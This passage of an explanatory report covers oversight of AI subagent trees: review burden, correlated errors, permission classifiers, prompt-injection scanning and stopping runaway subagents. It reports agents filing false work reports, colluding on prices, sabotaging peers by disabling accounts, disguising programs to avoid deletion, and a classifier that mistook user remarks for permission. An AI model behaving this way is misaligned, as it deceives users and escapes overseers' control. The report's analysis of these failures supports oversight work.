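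Task difficulty is a less reliable guide. Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on hard ProgramBench tasks, but they note that Samway and colleagues, who ran their own team of agents on all 200 tasks in the benchmark, found the largest gains on easy ones. Knowing why a single agent falls short is more useful. If it stops too early, a better instruction may be enough. For the board list, a fair test would compare subagents with a single agent that clears its old results and is not allowed to finish until it has a source for each of the 69 companies.

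## How much of the work no person reviews

Work is unreviewed if no person examines it before somebody uses the answer or an action takes effect. It makes sense to count unreviewed work per human initiation, by taking every action in the tree that one prompt started and subtracting those that a person looked at in time. For the board list, 69 subagents took five steps each and the orchestrator took two, for a total of 347 steps. A user who reads only the merged list has reviewed none of them. A user who also reads three subagents' full transcripts has reviewed 15 steps, leaving 332 unreviewed.

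The count shows how much work goes unreviewed, not how dangerous that work is, because it treats opening a web page and deleting a database as equal. The risk also depends on whether a mistake can be caught after the run. If a subagent gets a director's name wrong, the error does no harm until someone relies on it, so the user still has time to catch it. But if a subagent deletes a shared file or sends an email, a user who reads the transcript afterwards can only find out what happened.

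### Steps a user could read and steps a user does read

According to Moonshot AI, the main agent in Kimi's Agent Swarm oversees 15 of up to 4,000 steps. The main agent is also a model, so its oversight doesn't count as human review. Assuming a person needs 30 seconds to read a step, reading the main agent's 15 steps would take seven and a half minutes, and reading all 4,000 would take about 33 hours. Moonshot says the run itself can finish in minutes. Reading the 15 steps would show how the main agent split the task and what the subagents returned, but not how any subagent reached its conclusion.

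While a task runs, Kimi shows the user each subagent's progress, the tools it calls and the websites it visits. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default. Claude Code removes a background subagent's row from the panel as soon as the subagent succeeds, but keeps the row for 30 seconds if it fails. A subagent that returns a wrong answer without an error is therefore easier to miss than one that crashes.

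The best evidence on what people review comes from coding tools. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read a plan more attentively than a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

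The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that experienced users grant more autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt their agents more often. Some of them may therefore be watching for trouble instead of approving each step. The same paper separates the code an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way. Even careful code review can miss an action whose effects never appear in the code.

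Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) valued checking results afterwards but admitted to checking less carefully at times, such as when building prototypes. They found code they hadn't written slow to read, and felt they had to reread all of it after each correction because the agent might have changed other parts too. In the survey behind *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who reviewed each file understood the code better than people who accepted edits automatically, but less well than people who had worked with a chatbot.

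*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the software developer Groth runs a company alone with a layer of orchestrators. The company merged 662 sets of code changes into one product in five days. Even working twelve hours a day on nothing else, Groth would have had about five and a half minutes to review each set. A freshly started agent reviews the changes instead, and the orchestrators bring Groth the decisions they can't settle. These changes came from many requests, and none of the studies above counts how many subagent steps a person reads after a single request. Given the approval figures, the more plausible guess is that a person reads almost none of the steps in a tree of several hundred.

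### What drops out between the transcript and the answer

Suppose the subagent for a newly merged company finds an old web page that lists nine directors and a recent filing that lists ten. It uses the page and reports only nine names, which the orchestrator copies into the table of about 676 names that it gives the user. The subagent's transcript contains both documents, but its report doesn't mention the conflict, so someone who read only the orchestrator's conversation wouldn't find it.

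A report can also be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studies false or unsupported claims that agents make about their own actions and results. In one case, a user complained about missing database tables and the agent reported a fix, but its new routine discarded every command that should have created them. The researchers collected reliable examples by looking for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then conceded. This method finds only claims that a person doubted, and when an orchestrator reads the report instead, no user is there to object.

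*MCAIR* (2026) gives a more exact definition for one kind of false report:

$$\phi_{\text{exec}}(x,\tau) < \phi_{\text{report}}(x,R)$$

Here $x$ is the user's instruction, $\tau$ is the record of the agent's steps and $R$ is its final report. The left side expresses whether the record shows that the agent completed the task, and the right side whether the report claims it did. A subagent that couldn't open a company's website and filled in the names from memory satisfies the inequality if it reports a finished search, but not if it discloses that the names came from memory. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. Applying it requires $\tau$, which the orchestrator doesn't receive in Claude Code.

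### Rare mistakes in long runs

If each action has a probability $p$ of a harmful mistake and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ actions is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, a run of 50 actions has about a 5% chance of containing a harmful mistake. The chance rises to 29% for 345 actions and 98% for 4,000 actions, which would contain four mistakes on average. These figures depend heavily on $p$. If it is 0.01%, the chance for 4,000 actions falls to 33%. Nobody has a good general estimate of $p$.

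Splitting the same 4,000 actions into 80 requests of 50 actions each doesn't change the total risk. But the user then reads 80 answers, instead of one at the end, and can change course after any of them.

The weakest assumption here is that mistakes are independent. Suppose 80 subagents work from nearly the same prompt, and there is a 5% chance that an ambiguity in it misleads all of them, causing one mistake each. Otherwise, they make none. The average is still four mistakes per run, but 95% of runs now contain no mistakes and the rest contain 80. A user who had several good runs could reasonably come to trust the system just before a very bad one.

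### Why copies of one model fail together

Subagents often run on the same model, and the orchestrator writes their prompts to one pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much this matters when models estimate quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two different models. A standard formula converts a correlation $\rho$ among $n$ answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

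$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

By this calculation, 30 answers from one model were worth 1.10 independent answers, little more than one. With the correlation for different models, 30 answers would be worth about 1.65.

The experiment used small models that all answered the same questions. On the board list, each subagent works on a different company, so their errors should overlap less. They would still overlap if, for example, every subagent relied on the same outdated business directory. Using stronger models may not reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, were more likely to make the same errors.

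Agents also make similar choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents on the same model began building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a separate test, Anthropic let each agent in a group build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and come from different companies, but subagents of one request are closer to the laboratory case.

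### Experiments with peers and with a leader

In most of the experiments in Anthropic's August 2026 post, the agents were peers, so the results don't apply directly to an orchestrator with subagents.

| Experiment | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in 15 software projects | 45 peers with a forum, plus an arbiter agent | 266 flaws |
| Building a fantasy game | 10 to 80 agents, led by a "CEO" agent in one version | Poor games in every version |
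| Sharing a job queue | Peers without any other way to coordinate | 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs in one run |
| Setting prices | Three to eight competitors | Explicit price floors by round 3 when they could talk privately |
| Relying on scouts | One agent with four scripted sources, one of which lied | Accuracy near 85% for Claude Mythos 5, down to 62% for the Sonnet models |
| Pooling facts | Four peers who discussed and voted | About 85% correct for Mythos 5, 17–36% for the other models |
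| Rewriting one program in three languages | Three agents with incompatible orders | Sabotage, often followed by a truce |

The scout experiment comes closest to the orchestrator's position. One agent made decisions about a world it couldn't observe, relying entirely on scouts' reports. One scout was scripted to lie, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The agent could in principle detect the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. For the board list, only one subagent covers each company, so no other report would contradict a wrong one. Honest mistakes may also look different from the scripted lies in the experiment.

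In the fact-pooling experiment, each agent held some private information, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. Groups often settled on that choice, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. An orchestrator that gathers every report resembles the single agent, so a hierarchy might avoid the problem if the subagent with the decisive fact includes it in its summary.

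The game is the only project on the list that Anthropic ran both with and without a leader, and appointing a CEO agent made little difference. Every version produced a bad game, so the test was unlikely to reveal any advantage from having a leader. Older models proposed hundreds of code changes that nobody merged. Several newer models avoided conflicts mostly by not editing each other's files.

In the bug hunt, the arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was real and new. The group found far more flaws than the 21 found by separately assigned agents, but it also used about four times as many tokens and searched more widely. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within the directories that both searched. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of findings.

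In the language experiment, the agents had hours to act before a person looked. They assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, so they disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own programs to avoid deletion. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 episodes, while most episodes with the oldest models ended by force or never settled. An orchestrator has little reason to give its own subagents contradictory orders, but two people's separate requests could easily produce the same conflict.

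### How permission passes down the tree

Users can review an agent's actions before they happen instead of reading transcripts afterwards. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines which actions need approval. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode, which requires the user's approval for most file edits, shell commands and network access; an auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user; and a bypass mode, which skips almost all checks.

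A subagent normally inherits the permission mode of the main conversation. Its definition file can specify another mode, but Claude Code ignores that setting when the session is in auto mode, bypass mode, or the mode that accepts file edits. A user in those modes therefore can't use the definition file to make one subagent ask for approval. When the session is in Manual mode, Claude Code does apply a looser setting from the file, such as automatic acceptance of edits, though not bypass mode. A colleague may have written that file and saved it with the project. To set tighter limits on one subagent, a user has to take tools away from it or write a rule that blocks specific commands.

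In Manual mode, when a background subagent needs permission, a prompt naming the subagent appears in the main session. The user may have been doing something else and has to judge a command from a task they never saw assigned. An answer that lasts for the rest of the session applies everywhere in it, including the main conversation, so approving a script this way for the subagent on company 12 also approves it for the 57 companies that follow.

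The user has a strong incentive to answer like that, because if each of the 69 subagents fetched five pages and every fetch needed approval, the user would face 345 prompts. In Claude Code, forks are also the only subagents that have the tool for asking the user a question, so any other subagent that is unsure what the user meant has to guess or mention the doubt in its report.

Workflows add an approval before the launch. The prompt lists the planned phases and lets the user read the script first. How often it appears depends on the mode, as Anthropic documented in October 2026:

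| Session | When the user approves a workflow launch |
|---|---|
| Manual, or accepting edits | Every run, unless the user has turned the prompt off for a named workflow in that project |
| Auto | The first launch only, and never with ultracode on |
| Bypass | Never |
| Non-interactive | Never, but permission rules or the classifier can still block the launch |

In Manual mode, the user can turn off the prompt for a saved, built-in or plug-in workflow run by name, but not for a script that Claude has just written. In auto mode, approving any workflow once also approves later launches, including new scripts that the user has never seen. This removes a significant check if people examine plans more closely than commands, as the 39% rejection rate suggests, though some of those rejections surely concern taste rather than safety.

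Once launched, a workflow takes no further input from the user. It pauses only for its agents' permission prompts or a usage limit, and Anthropic suggests adding the tools a long run needs to the allow rules beforehand to avoid those prompts. A user who wants to approve each stage must run each one as a separate workflow.

Auto mode has been the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode regardless of plan. So for most people who haven't changed their settings, a model now approves the agent's actions.

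### The classifier that approves actions

This second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, checks a subagent's work at three points. Before the subagent starts, the classifier evaluates the task description and can block the task. During the run, it evaluates each action that isn't exempt. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the full action history, and if it finds a problem, Claude Code puts a warning at the top of the report.

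The check at the start exists because any delegated task appears fully authorized in the subagent's conversation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message there. If a user asked for a review of old code branches and the orchestrator told a subagent to delete them, the subagent's record would contain an order to delete them. In workflows, Claude Code also marks prompts that a script composed, and the classifier doesn't treat them as user requests.

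The final check comes too late to prevent anything and only produces a warning. Sometimes a separate safety system blocks the review, and Claude Code still delivers the report, labelled as unreviewed and untrusted.

Anthropic published miss rates for an early version of the classifier. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real actions in the sample, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

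A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions still leaves a substantial chance that at least one gets through. If 4,000 actions include four harmful ones on average and the classifier stops 83% of them, an average of 0.68 remain, and that chance is 49%. This assumes that the classifier checks every action, but it skips read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. It therefore doesn't check for errors such as a subtle bug that a subagent introduces there or a wrong name that it copies from a website.

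The classifier doesn't receive the results of tool calls either. This protects it from hostile text in files and web pages, but also prevents it from determining whether the job an agent is about to cancel belongs to the user. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the permission checker in Codex receives shortened tool results and can look things up. The paper tested the checkers of three coding tools on chores such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and found that they did better when given an explicit statement of what the user had authorized.

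If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes to the shared repository, even where its default rules would allow them. But it rereads the conversation for each check, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. A deny rule in the settings would still apply.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With five prompts per company, a user supervising the board list in Manual mode would reach 50 prompts by the tenth company.

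The testers knew that they were in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Still, they refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that a tired person adds little protection beyond the classifier.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

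In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode's checks turned off, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of that result. Automatic review made a larger difference in Codex, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. Anthropic's classifier missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to get past it, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it.

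If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A non-interactive session usually has nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

### Checks on what subagents report

A subagent may have read a web page that contains instructions aimed at the main conversation, so Claude Code scans every subagent's final report before Claude reads it. The scan neutralizes text that imitates Claude Code's own system messages, and it adds a marker if the report contains such text or mentions settings that turn off permissions. It doesn't remove anything or check whether the content is malicious. An ordinary sentence such as "the user has already agreed to delete the old files" passes through unchanged and unmarked.

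A header partly covers that case by stating that instructions and claims of approval inside a report are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. Claude could still follow them, but any resulting action would have to pass the usual permission checks. Neither the scan nor the header checks whether the report is accurate, so a report that names only nine members of a ten-person board would pass both.

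Only an agent that goes back to the evidence can catch an error of that kind, and the built-in deep-research workflow has several agents vote on each claim. Their votes are worth less if they tend to miss the same errors as the first agent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. They did this in a fresh context, without knowing which model had produced each answer. They were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. Workflow agents use the session's model by default, so the checker normally runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

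Using a second model helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared 900 reviews of code and documents with known errors. One review by the same model in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors. This was more than two reviews by the same model found, but it still missed over four in ten. All the material was in Korean and the models date from early 2026, so current reviewers might well find more.

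Verifiers can also judge by the wrong signs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* notes that model judges may rely on surface signals of completion, such as a confident closing sentence. To check the board list usefully, a verifier would have to open the company's latest filing, because one that reads only the subagent's report would see nine plausible names and approve them.

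### When a tree is easier to audit than one long run

Dividing work among subagents can also make it easier to check. A single agent's 345 steps form one record, in which step 300 may depend on step 12. With 69 subagents, each record has five steps and one stated task, and a reader can judge it without reading the other 68. Someone who doubts the directors listed for one company can go straight to that company's file.

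Short records may also help automated reviewers. Anthropic's classifier got worse at recognizing unauthorized actions when it was given the agent's messages and the tool results along with the commands. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's framing less likely to influence the judgement. The comparison varied what the transcripts contained, not the number of agents, so it supports the case for subagents only by analogy.

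A user can also give a subagent fewer tools than the main agent has, which removes some risks without anyone having to watch. The user has to choose those tools carefully, because a reviewer subagent meant to be read-only can still change files if it keeps access to the command line. Anthropic's documentation includes a stricter example, in which a small program checks every command from a database subagent and rejects anything except queries.

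Separate records also make it practical to check a random sample. Reading ten of the 69 transcripts takes 25 minutes at 30 seconds a step. If 14 of the subagents relied on an outdated source, the sample has about a 91% chance of including at least one of them. If only one did, the chance is 14%. The tendency of copies to fail together undermines voting, but it helps here because a reviewer can find a fault that many subagents share by reading a single transcript.

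A sample of transcripts doesn't cover the step in which the orchestrator combines the reports. For a list of names, ordinary software can check that step. A few lines of code could compare the final table with the 69 reports and find any company or director dropped in the merge, but not a director whom no subagent had found.

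## Stopping a request whose subagents are still running

A user who spots a problem during a run will usually try to stop it. If 20 subagents are looking up company boards at that moment, "stop" could mean any of five things:

- End the orchestrator's reply, perhaps because the answer is going in the wrong direction.
- End one subagent that is stuck and leave the other 19 alone.
- End the whole agent tree.
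- End the programs that the agents launched, such as a script that downloads company filings. These run as separate processes and can continue without the agent.
- Undo what the agents did, for example by restoring a spreadsheet that several of them had edited.

Current products cover the first four unevenly, often with a separate control for each. Undoing the work is usually left to the user.

### How a stop reaches the whole tree

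Cascading cancellation is a stop that reaches every descendant of the stopped agent. The software marks the request as cancelled and has to block new subagents at the same moment. Otherwise the orchestrator could start another subagent just after the software had listed the ones to stop, and the new one would never get the stop signal. The software also has to cancel subagents that are waiting to start. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, runs eight subagents at once by default and queues the rest, so a stop that reached only the running ones would let the next eight begin.

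The stop signal then has to travel down the tree. If each parent passes it to its own children, every layer adds a delay, and a crashed parent prevents the signal from reaching any agent below it. A central register of agents avoids both problems. According to Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)*, all agents in a Codex tree share one control component, which can list and interrupt them.

The next stage is acknowledgement, which can mean either that an agent has received the stop signal or that it has stopped. Software that treats receipt of the signal as proof of stopping will report success too early. In the last stage, cleanup, the software ends leftover processes, closes connections and saves partial results, which may take longer than all the earlier stages together.

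Programmers faced this problem before language models. Martin Sústrik's 2016 essay *Structured Concurrency* named the rule that no child task may outlive its parent, and Nathaniel J. Smith developed it in *Notes on structured concurrency, or: Go statement considered harmful* (2018). In Smith's Python library, Trio, a programmer starts parallel tasks inside a block called a nursery. The program can't leave the block until every task in it has ended, and if one task fails, the nursery cancels the others. Under this rule, nothing a parent started can still be running after the parent ends, so a user only has to stop the root task and wait for it to end.

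Under the strict rule, however, a task that never ends can hold up its parent forever. Trio therefore lets programmers set time limits, but a task reacts to cancellation only at certain points in its code, so stopping it still takes time.

Agent software follows the rule in some settings and breaks it in others. In a Claude Code terminal session, a subagent waits for any subagents it started before it finishes. In non-interactive runs, according to Anthropic, a background subagent can outlast the one that started it and then report to the main conversation. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes a further departure, in which subagents keep running after their parent finishes normally or times out. This is reasonable, because a parent's time limit shouldn't destroy an hour of a subagent's work, but it means that subagents may still be running when a user sees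 that the parent has ended.

### How much happens before the stop arrives

If $n$ agents each act every $s$ seconds and a stop takes $t$ seconds to reach them, they take about

$$A = \frac{n\,t}{s}$$

more actions. With 20 subagents, one action every 3 seconds and a delay of 10 seconds, that is about 67 actions. A single agent would take about 3. If the signal reached the subagents one after another, evenly spread over the 10 seconds, the average delay would be 5 seconds and they would take about 33.

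If 0.1% of actions are harmful mistakes, as assumed earlier, the 67 extra actions have a 6.5% chance of including at least one, compared with 0.3% for a single agent. The real rate may well be higher, because people tend to press stop after seeing something go wrong. At a 1% rate, the chances are 49% and 3%.

The time a user takes to notice the problem often matters more than the delay in stopping the subagents. In two minutes, the same 20 subagents take 800 actions. Five subagents would take 200 in that time and 17 more during the delay. Using fewer subagents therefore limits the damage both before and after the user stops the request, while a faster stop limits only the damage afterward.

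Stopping instantly isn't always best. Software can safely cut off a model halfway through a response, because the unfinished text hasn't done anything yet. But killing a program that is halfway through writing a file may damage the file. Letting such an action finish makes the request take longer to stop.

### What the controls in current products do

The table shows the narrowest and broadest controls that the three makers document. The Claude Code entries date from October and November 2026, and the Codex entries from March 2026.

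| Control | What it ends | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Esc at a background subagent's permission prompt | One tool call | The subagent |
| Claude Code: x on a subagent in the task list | That subagent | The main conversation |
| Claude Code: x on a workflow | The run, though some agents' processes may take time to exit | The main conversation |
| Codex: Esc or Ctrl+C | The agent's current turn | Programs running in background terminals |
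| Codex: /stop | Programs in background terminals | The agent's current turn |
| OpenClaw: Stop on a parent run | The run and all its descendants | Unrelated work in the same session |
| OpenClaw: /stop in the chat | The session's work, its queue and its active subagents | Other sessions |
| OpenClaw: the chat.abort call without a run's identifier | The chat's current work | The subagents |

In OpenClaw, /stop ends the whole tree of agents, but in Codex it only ends programs that an agent left running in the background. Until March 2026, pressing Esc in Codex interrupted the agent and also ended those programs. friel-openai (2026), in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code, explains that this surprised people who wanted to interrupt the agent but keep, say, a local web server running. Stopping both the agent and its background programs now takes two commands.

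Users can also mistake denying an action for stopping an agent. If a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user presses Esc, this denies only that tool call. The subagent keeps running and may look for another way to do the same thing.

If some subagents don't stop, OpenClaw reports an error with the number that stopped and the number that didn't. The user can then look up those still running and cancel them again. Similarly, Anthropic says that a stopped workflow run in Claude Code stays in the task panel while any of its agents' processes are running, and that stopping it a second time signals those processes again.

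If a user or an administrator disables workflows in Claude Code, nobody can start a new one, but any workflow already running continues. Anthropic's *Agent view* explains that a session started from Claude Code's agent view, a screen for managing several sessions, also continues after the user closes the view. A user who exits Claude Code during a workflow may get to choose between stopping the run and moving it to the background.

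Some products rely on the orchestrator to pass on a user's request to stop a subagent. In September 2026, according to OpenAI, the sidebar of ChatGPT Work on the web showed what each subagent was doing but had no button to stop a single one. In the Codex extension for code editors, users could stop all running subagents from a panel, where available. To stop just one, OpenAI recommended asking Codex to stop it.

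A typed request to stop is a weaker control than a button because a model has to read it, interpret it and call the right tool. The model may also read it late. In Claude Code, a user can send an urgent message to one agent, but if that agent is writing a response, it finishes before reading the message. If the agent is waiting for a shell command, Claude Code moves the command to the background where possible, and the command keeps running. Typing "stop" might therefore halt the agent's plan but leave its last command running.

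Developers who build on OpenAI's Agents API get more precise controls. An application can cancel the current turn and keep the conversation, or delete the session. OpenAI warns that physical cleanup may continue for a while after a deletion. Cancellation events include the subagent's identifier, so an application can check which agents' turns have ended. In OpenAI's sample code, only the main agent's cancellation interrupts the program, so developers who want to confirm that every subagent's turn has ended must add that check.

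### When a stop has to reach other companies' software

When subagents use tools that run elsewhere, as they often do, stopping the work depends on software that the agent's maker doesn't control. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Under its rules, as revised in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), an agent's software can cancel a request by sending a notice or, over a web connection, by closing the response stream.

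When a tool's server receives a cancellation notice, the Model Context Protocol recommends that the server stop working on the request, free its resources and send no answer. The server may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The sender gets no confirmation either way.

For long jobs, MCP has a separate cancellation request, which the server must acknowledge. But according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The job's status may still be "working" after the acknowledgement, and the job may complete. The agent's software may delete its own record of the job as soon as it requests cancellation, but then it can't check later whether the job ended.

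Stopping a tool also depends on the tool's own code. MCP's Ruby toolkit never ends a tool by force, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, so a long-running tool has to check regularly for cancellation. A tool that downloads company filings and checks after every hundred could download up to a hundred more after a stop, and one that never checks will download them all.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company, and includes a command to cancel the task. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, if the other agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no further updates on the task after cancelling it, though this doesn't mean the agent has stopped working. The copy of the specification published by General Intelligence Systems also includes an error for tasks that can't be cancelled in their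 current state.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to work together without revealing their plans or tools. The user's software may therefore be unable to tell whether another company's agent has started subagents. Only that company can ensure that a stop request reaches them.

Some toolkits give agents a deadline to stop on their own. According to a2akit's *Cancellation*, an A2A agent first gets a chance to notice the cancellation and end its work cleanly. If it doesn't, the software forces a cancellation after a timeout. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to agents, adopted an optional cancellation message in June 2026. According to its *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026), an agent may answer the message with a partial result, so finished work isn't necessarily lost. For the board list, that result could be the 40 boards the agent had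 already found.

### Failed stops and stale displays

When a stop seems to fail, the display may be out of date, or a process may still be running. A stale display is mostly a nuisance, but a running process uses memory and computing power and may still change files. The bug reports below include both problems, and most come from a single user.

| Product and version | Still running? | Cause and status |
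|---|---|---|
| Cursor 3.9.8 | No | The display didn't register that subagents had finished; staff had an internal bug report |
| Cursor's command-line tool, August 2026 | Probably not | Staff blamed placeholder entries left by interrupted calls |
| Cursor with Linux on Windows | Yes, test programs | The processes lost their parent; reason unknown |
| Claude Code on Linux, issue 19045 | Yes, subagent processes | Unconfirmed |
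| Claude Code 2.1.29 in Cursor 2.4.27 | Yes, subagent processes | Probably Cursor's terminal |
| Antigravity 2.3.1 | Yes, processes named "log" | Undetermined |
| Antigravity 1.22.2 | Yes, tool servers | Antigravity didn't end them with the conversation |
| Codex, April 2026 | Yes, tool servers | Known; a new shutdown function addresses it |

Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents. In *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*, a user reports that the editor listed subagents as working although their transcripts recorded a successful end and no process was running. The problem began when the user interrupted a subagent by sending a new message. The "Stop All" button did nothing, and the entries remained after a complete restart. In *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*, the editor showed three subagents as starting up for hours after they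 had returned their results. Cursor's staff said the subagents in *CLI: GPT-5.6 Sol starts tons of tasks, and they never finish* had most likely finished too.

*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes the opposite case, in which four test programs launched by an agent kept running after the user closed Cursor. They ran for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core, and the editor showed no sign of them. The user confirmed from the operating system's process list that they were orphans, processes that keep running after the process that started them has ended.

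Google's Antigravity had both faults at once. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* reports that a test command had printed its final result, but the tool still listed it as running and the cancel button had no effect. Leftover processes also took up nearly all the remaining processor capacity until the user ended them by hand. The user saw this with three different models, which suggests a fault in Antigravity's own software. The user also worried that an agent might start duplicate commands because the old ones still looked active.

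Many orphans are processes other than agents, such as MCP servers. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) traces one such leak in Codex. Each subagent opened its own connections to MCP tools, which started new server processes on the user's computer. When the subagent finished, Codex ended its shell processes but not these servers. *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends* describes a similar leak in Antigravity, where the largest server used about 65 megabytes of memory. If each of the 69 subagents for the board list left one server of that size running, the servers would use about 4.5 gigabytes. These servers don't call a model, so they use no tokens and start no new work.

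Orphaned subagents are potentially more serious. According to SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, a summary of issue 19045 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, subagent processes stayed in memory after a session ended, whether it crashed, timed out or closed normally. SynapseAI blames a configuration problem in OpenClaw, which is a different product, so this explanation is doubtful. SynapseAI's suggested remedy also needs care, because the command ends every Claude process whose command line contains the resume option, including any session the user resumed on purpose.

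*Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* reports that one process per subagent kept running until the computer ran out of memory. Claude Code ended its subagents properly in an ordinary terminal, which suggests that Cursor caused the problem.

It is sometimes unclear whether old subagents are still running. A Codex user in *Sub Agent Limit Bug* could start only two subagents instead of six, even after waiting 12 hours, and suspected that old ones were still running unseen. Restarting the editor restored all six. Hidden subagents would explain this, but so would a count of running subagents that had failed to go down.

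A display can also omit subagents that are still running. OpenClaw stops counting a run with no recorded end as active after two hours, or after the run's own time limit plus a short grace period, whichever is longer. This removes dead entries, but a subagent with no time limit that is still working after three hours could be missing from the list.

### What happens when work resumes

A stopped subagent can sometimes be resumed. Claude Code blocks Claude from resuming a subagent that the user stopped, but if Claude stopped it, Claude can resume it with a message as soon as the old run has exited. The user can lift the block by typing into the subagent's transcript while its row is still in the panel, where it stays for 30 seconds after the stop. The block applies only to that subagent, so by itself it wouldn't prevent Claude from giving the same task to a new one.

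In Codex, a subagent can continue after being interrupted. The code change *feat: make interrupt state not final for multi-agents* made "interrupted" a separate status, and a parent can interrupt a subagent's current turn to give it new instructions. By default, Codex also adds a note about the interruption to the agent's context, which should make the model less likely to assume its last step succeeded.

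In *Codex "Stop" works, but task resumes old plan and ignores new instruction*, a user reports that pressing Esc ended the current action, but after they typed new constraints, Codex went back to the old plan and repeated a step that had run out of memory. The user suspected that the old run had never ended. Alternatively, the run may have ended and the model may have followed the earlier plan in its context.

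OpenClaw automatically resumes interrupted subagents after its central program, the gateway, restarts. It needs no new prompt to do so, even if someone killed the gateway by force. This is useful after a crash, but a user who kills the gateway to halt runaway subagents may find them working again after the restart, so it is safer to cancel them explicitly first. If the same subagent needs recovery several times in quick succession, OpenClaw stops resuming it.

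For workflows, Claude Code won't relaunch a stopped run until all its old agents have exited. Without this rule, two copies of the same agent could edit the same files. Stopping a single agent counts as a failure, but stopping the whole run doesn't, so the user's choice affects how much work survives. If the thirtieth company's subagent gets stuck when 40 others have finished, and the user stops only that one, 40 subagents have to run after a relaunch, compared with 29 if the user stops the whole run.

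After leaving Claude Code, the user has to resume the same session to use these saved results, because a new session starts the workflow from the beginning.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping a request prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. File edits and sent messages remain, and the tokens have already been used. The same is true when a run ends because it reached its budget rather than because a person stopped it. Half-finished work can be worse than none, as when a user stops a migration of 500 files after 200 and the program may not run because the migrated files are incompatible with the rest.

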